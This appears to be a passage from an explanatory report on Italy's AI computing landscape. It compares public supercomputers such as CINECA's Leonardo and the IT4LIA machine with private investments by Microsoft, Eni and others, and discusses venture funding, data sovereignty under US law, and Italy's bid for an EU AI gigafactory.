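The €1 billion is a ceiling, and it is unclear how much CDP Venture Capital has invested under Article 23. Some deals are public. In late 2025 its Artificial Intelligence Fund led a €70 million round in Generative Bionics, a humanoid robot company that grew out of the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. The other investors included the venture arm of the American chipmaker AMD, so only part of the €70 million was Italian public money. Earlier that year CDP Venture Capital joined a much larger round for Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that compresses AI models so they need less computing power.

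Deals of this kind are not enough to work out how much of the €1 billion remains, because CDP Venture Capital runs several funds, some of which hold money from other sources. The published size of a round also includes the money from all the investors.

### Why the fund does not pay for CINECA's machines

Article 23 permits only equity and "quasi-equity" investments. An equity investor receives part of a company in return for money. Quasi-equity covers arrangements that fall between a loan and a shareholding, such as a loan that the investor can later convert into shares.

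Suppose a fund pays €10 million for 20% of a start-up. If another company later buys the whole start-up for €150 million, the fund receives €30 million, which it can return to its investors or reinvest. If the start-up fails, the fund may lose the full €10 million. Fund managers therefore look for companies that could become much more valuable.

CINECA does not fit this model. It is a non-profit consortium and does not own Leonardo, so it cannot offer an investor the prospect of a profitable sale. Public authorities pay for such a machine for the research it makes possible and do not expect a financial return.

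Italy's half of the €290 million IT4LIA contract is €145 million, so the €1 billion fund would cover the national share of almost seven such contracts. But parliament would have to pass a different measure to spend the money that way.

The fund could still affect computing indirectly, because start-ups may spend part of the money they receive on GPU time. If a start-up wins free hours through the AI Factory, none of the fund's money goes to CINECA. If it needs more time or faster access, it may rent GPUs from a commercial cloud provider, quite possibly an American one, in which case Italian public money would pay for foreign computing services.

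Article 23 might also allow an investment in a company that designs chips or builds data centres. It covers "enabling" technologies, and the examples include quantum technology and mobile edge computing, which places computing equipment close to the users of a phone network. Conventional AI data centres are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive. The company would still have to be highly innovative, with strong growth potential and operations in Italy. The company would own its machines, and the state would have only the influence its investment gave it.

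The main argument for the fund is that it can help keep AI companies and the models they develop in Italian ownership. Without it, Italian start-ups may turn to foreign investors, who could ask them to move their headquarters or research abroad. A public shareholder can make that less likely. But the fund does not guarantee lasting Italian control, because a venture capital fund normally sells its shares after some years, and the highest bidder may be foreign. The government can sometimes block a takeover or set conditions on it under its separate "golden power" over strategic companies.

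### CDP's pilot scheme with CINECA

CDP, the state lender, is also helping to connect companies with public supercomputers. It and CINECA are offering Italian firms help with trial AI projects through the IT4LIA AI Factory, as Salerno (2026) reported on 30 November in *AI industriale, CDP e Cineca insieme per facilitare l’accesso al supercalcolo*. The arrangement involves CDP itself and provides services rather than equity.

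CDP identifies suitable companies and helps them define a project. CINECA supplies specialists, computing time and a place to test the system, first in a feasibility study and then in practical trials. The aim is to find out how much computing an application needs, what it would cost to run and what benefit it would bring. A company can train and check a model before deciding whether to buy its own equipment.

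Salerno names two companies. Irritec, which makes irrigation systems, is exploring AI for decisions in the field, and Tea Tek, an engineering group, wants to make its company information easier to consult. Neither application requires a frontier model, and for the second, a firm can often connect an existing language model to its own documents instead of training a new one.

For firms like these, advice may be more useful than a large allocation of GPU-hours. A small manufacturer may not know whether its project needs one GPU or a hundred, and a wrong guess could be expensive. But the pilots cover only the experimental stage, so a company that wants to use its system every day will then need permanent computing capacity, on its own premises or from a commercial provider.

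## Do Microsoft's data centres and other private compute undercut or complement the public machines?

Private data centres mostly complement CINECA's machines, because the two serve different users and do different work. They conflict more over public offices' data, which can be subject to American law when it is on an American company's servers, and over electricity for large new sites. Italian companies are also trying to build on a bigger scale, through a bid for an EU gigafactory and Eni's decision to open its supercomputers to other firms.

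### The promised billions

On 2 October 2024 Microsoft promised to invest €4.3 billion over two years in AI and cloud infrastructure in northern Italy. The investment would make its ItalyNorth cloud region (a group of data centres that customers use as one location) one of Microsoft's largest in Europe, Pollina and Armellini reported in *Microsoft to make $4.8 billion AI, cloud investment in Italy*. Prime Minister Meloni met the company's president, Brad Smith, the same day, and the Italian government's *President Meloni meets with Microsoft President Brad Smith* (2024) records her satisfaction with a plan that would help make Italy "a digital hub in the Mediterranean". The statement does not mention sovereignty, and a country can be a hub for data traffic regardless of who owns the servers.

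The two years ended in October 2026, and it is unclear how much of the money Microsoft has spent or how much capacity it has added. According to *Microsoft Pavilion* (Salerno, 2026), the company opened a centre in Rome in November where people can try out AI and cloud services. The centre's themes include digital sovereignty, and it offers training programmes for schools. Its opening does not show how much progress Microsoft has made in the northern region.

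Microsoft was the last of the big American cloud companies to open a region in Italy, in 2023. Amazon had opened one in 2020, Oracle in 2021 and Google in 2022, according to DatacenterDynamics. In late 2024 Amazon promised another €1.2 billion over five years for its Milan region.

Newer projects are similar in size to Microsoft's. Radiocor's *Data center* reports that the cabinet approved two investment programmes in July 2026, each worth about €4 billion. In one, Equinix, an American company that rents out data-centre space, plans seven centres near Milan. The other, the Cavour Hyperscale Campus, would replace a former power station at Trino, in Piedmont. By November, Sky TG24's *Data center in Italia, 37 mld d'investimenti potenziali* (2026) put potential investment in Italian data centres at €37 billion.

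| Project | Sum | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, northern Italy | €4.3 billion pledged for 2024–2026 | Region open since 2023; extent of the expansion unclear |
| Amazon, Milan | €1.2 billion pledged over five years | Region open since 2020; extent of the expansion unclear |
| Equinix, near Milan | €4 billion planned for 2026–2033 | Cabinet approval |
| Cavour campus, Trino | About €4 billion planned | Cabinet approval; permit due by end of 2027, first section by end of 2028 |
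| IT4LIA supercomputer | €290 million contract | Signed in April 2026; still being deployed in June |

Microsoft's pledge is about 15 times the IT4LIA contract, but the two sums pay for different things. A cloud region also runs email, databases and file storage, and only part of its hardware is for AI. The IT4LIA contract covers the purchase and maintenance of one AI machine, which will go into an existing CINECA site. It also binds the supplier to deliver, whereas Microsoft can spend less than it announced, or spend the money later.

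Electrical power is a better measure of physical scale. The Trino campus is designed for 300 to 400 megawatts. Leonardo draws about 7.5 megawatts when it runs the TOP500 benchmark, so the campus could power 40 to 50 machines like it.

### Different users and different work

In 2024, only 5% of Leonardo's computing power went to contracts and calls for industrial projects, according to *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, a June 2026 Bank of Italy paper. Based on CINECA's figures for the Booster, that would be about 5.5 million GPU-hours, enough for 22 final training runs like Minerva's. Most companies that rent computing from Microsoft were therefore never CINECA's users, so Microsoft could not have taken them from CINECA.

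Leonardo also runs work differently from a commercial cloud. A researcher submits a program to a queue, and the system starts it when enough nodes are free. That suits training, since a developer can save a half-trained model and resume later. A hospital's booking assistant, however, has to answer patients within seconds at any hour, so it needs capacity that is always available. Commercial clouds sell such capacity, usually with a contractual guarantee.

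A start-up can train its model on free public hours and then run the finished product on a commercial cloud. This division will become less clear when the IT4LIA machine opens, because it will have its own partition for running models.

Public investment has not fallen since Microsoft's announcement, and the contracts for LISA and the IT4LIA machine both came after it. There is no sign that ministers treated Microsoft's data centres as a substitute, though the timing of the contracts is only weak evidence because planning for both projects began before the announcement.

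The Bank of Italy paper gives reason to doubt that more hardware, public or private, would help most firms. In its survey of companies with at least 20 employees, 32% used AI in early 2026 but only 5% used it intensively. Firms that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of skills. The paper calls Italy's position in supercomputing relatively favourable but says this is not enough to spread AI through industry, because universities and research centres have been the main users of public machines.

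For access, it recommends shared use of the machines, computing credits and technical help. Firms would have to accept CINECA's queues and procedures if they could spend the credits only there, but letting them spend the credits anywhere would send part of the subsidy to American cloud companies.

### American law and the risk of losing access

Microsoft has servers near Milan, but the company is subject to American law. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the data are stored abroad. They need a warrant or another legal order, which the provider can challenge in court.

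Such an order can conflict with European law. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's demand for personal data is recognised only if it rests on an international agreement, although some other legal grounds may allow a transfer. A provider that receives an American order could therefore have to break either European or American law. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand over French citizens' data without the French authorities' consent. He added that this had not happened.

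A foreign provider could also withdraw a service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions, but Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. A year later the United States temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's advanced models, according to Teleborsa's *Microsoft finanzia i data center di Mistral*.

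For a public office, losing access to a service may be a more serious risk than a request for data. An American order for one suspect's emails affects a few people, whereas a suspended service could stop the office from working. Moving to another supplier takes months or years if staff have built their procedures around one company's software.

CINECA is less exposed to both risks because it runs its own machines. An American order to NVIDIA would not give NVIDIA access to the files on Leonardo. Export controls could still prevent CINECA from buying the next generation of chips, but the ones it has would keep working.

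### What the companies offer in reply

Microsoft addresses concerns about data location mainly through its EU Data Boundary, completed in February 2025. The company commits to storing and processing European customers' data for its main cloud services within the EU and the European Free Trade Association, with some exceptions. This reduces data transfers out of the region, but Microsoft remains under American jurisdiction.

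Microsoft has also promised to challenge government demands for its European customers' data where it has a legal basis, and to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. These promises have some value, since Microsoft fought the American government over emails stored in Ireland before the CLOUD Act settled the matter. But an American court would decide whether such challenges succeeded.

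Encryption offers stronger protection. If a customer keeps the keys outside Microsoft's systems, Microsoft can hand over only unreadable files if it is ordered to disclose them. But an AI model normally has to work on readable data, so the server must decrypt the files in its memory. Specialised processors can isolate that memory from the provider's staff, although the customer then has to trust their design.

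Microsoft also sells Azure Local, a version of its cloud that customers run on their own premises. Under a July 2026 agreement with the French AI company Mistral, these customers can run Mistral's open models even with no internet connection, Teleborsa reported. Microsoft will spend billions of dollars on computing from Mistral, and Azure cloud customers will be able to build software in Mistral's data centres.

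A disconnected system removes most of the concern about American access, because Microsoft doesn't hold the data and has no connection through which it could switch the system off. The customer still needs Microsoft for updates and has to employ people who can run the system. Mistral's data centres have a French operator, but they will use thousands of NVIDIA chips.

### The state's own cloud

The Polo Strategico Nazionale (PSN), the state's cloud for public bodies, is an Italian example of these compromises. A company of the same name has run it since 2022 under a 13-year concession, from four data centres in Lazio and Lombardy. Its founding shareholders were TIM with 45%, Leonardo S.p.A. with 25%, CDP with 20% and the economy ministry's IT company, Sogei, with 10%.

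PSN offers private cloud services on its own equipment but also sells services based on technology from Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In one arrangement, a public office uses an American company's cloud region while PSN keeps the encryption keys. In another, PSN's staff run the American company's cloud software in PSN's data centres.

The second arrangement gives Italy much more control. The data are in Italy, an Italian company administers the system, and the American supplier does not normally hold anything that a US court could order it to produce. PSN would still need the supplier for licences and security updates. In the first arrangement the American company runs the servers, so the protection depends mainly on the keys.

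It is unclear how much of PSN's work runs on American technology, so its Italian ownership alone does not show how independent it is. The 2021 national cloud strategy deliberately allowed Italian operators to run licensed foreign software, even for sensitive public data, because public offices wanted functions that the large American clouds already had.

PSN competes with Microsoft for public contracts and also resells Microsoft's technology, while CINECA does neither. Because Microsoft has a cloud region in Milan, it can benefit from the AI law's optional preference for suppliers with Italian data centres.

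### Competition for electricity and staff

Developers have asked to connect 108 gigawatts of data centres to the Italian grid, according to figures from the grid operator Terna cited by the journalist Federica Meta (2026) in *Data center per l’AI, la rete elettrica detta i tempi dei cantieri*. That is nearly twice Italy's record peak demand. Only about 2 gigawatts are for projects ready to start, so the total is a poor guide to what companies will build.

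Even 2 gigawatts is more than 250 times Leonardo's consumption. The government's committee for attracting foreign investment wants to avoid "saturation" in places that already have many data centres, Sky TG24 reported, and the government is working with the regions on a plan to steer new ones elsewhere. CINECA's existing machines are already connected to the grid and use little power by comparison. A gigafactory would need far more power and would have to compete for it.

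Competition for staff could affect CINECA sooner. The consortium is already understaffed, and cloud companies look for the same engineers. It is unclear how many people CINECA has lost to them. In 2024 Microsoft promised to train more than a million Italians in AI and digital skills by the end of 2025, but a programme of that size mostly reaches ordinary users and is unlikely to produce many people who can run a supercomputer.

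### Italian companies with their own machines

CINECA agreed in December 2024 to work more closely with the defence company Leonardo S.p.A., which has a supercomputer called davinci-1 in Genoa. Under their memorandum, CINECA provides computing for research, training and technology transfer, and the company turns the results into industrial services. Leonardo S.p.A. will also lend CINECA capacity when CINECA cannot handle its own workload, according to the company's *High-performance computing and artificial intelligence* (2024).

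The company's announcement gives no amount of money or computing time. The spare capacity is also likely to be small, because davinci-1 ran at about 5 petaflop/s at its launch, roughly a fiftieth of the speed of the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna.

On 28 July 2026 the energy company Eni said it would open part of the capacity of its HPC6 and HPC7 supercomputers to other firms, start-ups and research centres. Both machines are at Ferrera Erbognone, south-west of Milan. HPC7 started running in June with almost 14,000 GPUs. Together the two reach 1,048 petaflop/s, more than four times Leonardo's speed, according to Linkiesta's *Eni apre il proprio supercalcolo all’ecosistema italiano dell’innovazione* (2026), which largely follows Eni's own account.

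Eni will provide AI services to outside users for projects of common interest with the company. CINECA's reviewers, by contrast, judge a proposal on its merits. A company working on batteries may find Eni a natural partner, but a competitor may not want to run confidential work on Eni's computers. Eni will also keep using the machines for its own research and has not said how much time outsiders will get.

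Six organisations had expressed interest by the time of the announcement: Domyn, Almawave, Dompé, the IT company Reply, the commodities trader Mercuria and the Bruno Kessler Foundation, a research institute in Trento. The first three have already worked with CINECA.

Eni is therefore a more direct alternative to CINECA than Microsoft, at least for companies that train models. It could shorten the queue in Bologna by taking some of the largest industrial jobs, but it could also take the customers whose projects help CINECA show that public supercomputers benefit industry.

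### The gigafactory bid

The largest Italian plan is a bid for one of up to seven AI gigafactories, under a call that EuroHPC JU opened on 30 July 2026. The call's widely quoted total of €30 billion includes more than €20 billion of expected private investment, and part of the public money depends on the next EU budget, according to Digitalic's *Gigafactory AI, l'Europa apre il bando da 30 miliardi* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the money committed so far at about €1 billion and noted that the chips would still be American.

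The Italian team, at least as publicly described, has changed during the year. In June, Adnkronos' *AI Gigafactory* (2026) named TIM as the future operator, alongside Eni, Leonardo S.p.A. and the telecommunications companies Fibercop and Fastweb. CINECA and the Turin institute AI4I were to coordinate with public institutions. Mannelli's *IA, alleanza italiana da 1,2 miliardi per la Gigafactory Ue* (2026) reports that by October the prime minister's office had held two meetings with the heads of Eni, Enel, Leonardo S.p.A., Saipem, Snam, Terna, Fibercop and CDP. Neither TIM nor CINECA is on that list, and it is unclear whether they have kept their roles.

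The economy ministry was to set up a new company for the project. Mannelli, citing Corriere della Sera, puts the cost at €1.2 billion for the first phase and €2.2 billion for the next, and says the total could exceed €5 billion. At the IT4LIA machine's estimated price per GPU, €1.2 billion would buy about 33,000 GPUs if none of it went on buildings or power. The European Commission's original idea of a gigafactory in 2025 was a site with about 100,000 advanced chips.

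*Ecco perché la Gigafactory italiana per l'AI* (Zapponini, 2026) describes Genoa as a possible site for Italy's AI gigafactory. In October, the undersecretary, Butti, said only that the city was qualified to be part of the team, according to Torino Oggi's *Butti* (2026). Italy is seeking one of the largest sites, and Zapponini lists Germany and a joint Spanish and Portuguese bid as competitors.

The bid has some support from the opposition. Francesco Boccia, a Democratic Party senator, told Corriere della Sera that a strong project would deserve cross-party backing, but that a gigafactory would not be enough. He argues that the state should own technology as well as buy it, and he also wants a publicly controlled national AI hub to turn computing power into research, models and companies. The hub would be separate from the existing state cloud, although the name he proposes is very similar.

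EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived, although bidders often wait until the last days. It is unclear whether Italy submitted its bid on time. The enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso, expects a decision in the first part of 2027, according to Radiocor's *AI*. The first sites are due to open within 18 months of the award, so an Italian gigafactory chosen in March 2027 could open as late as September 2028.
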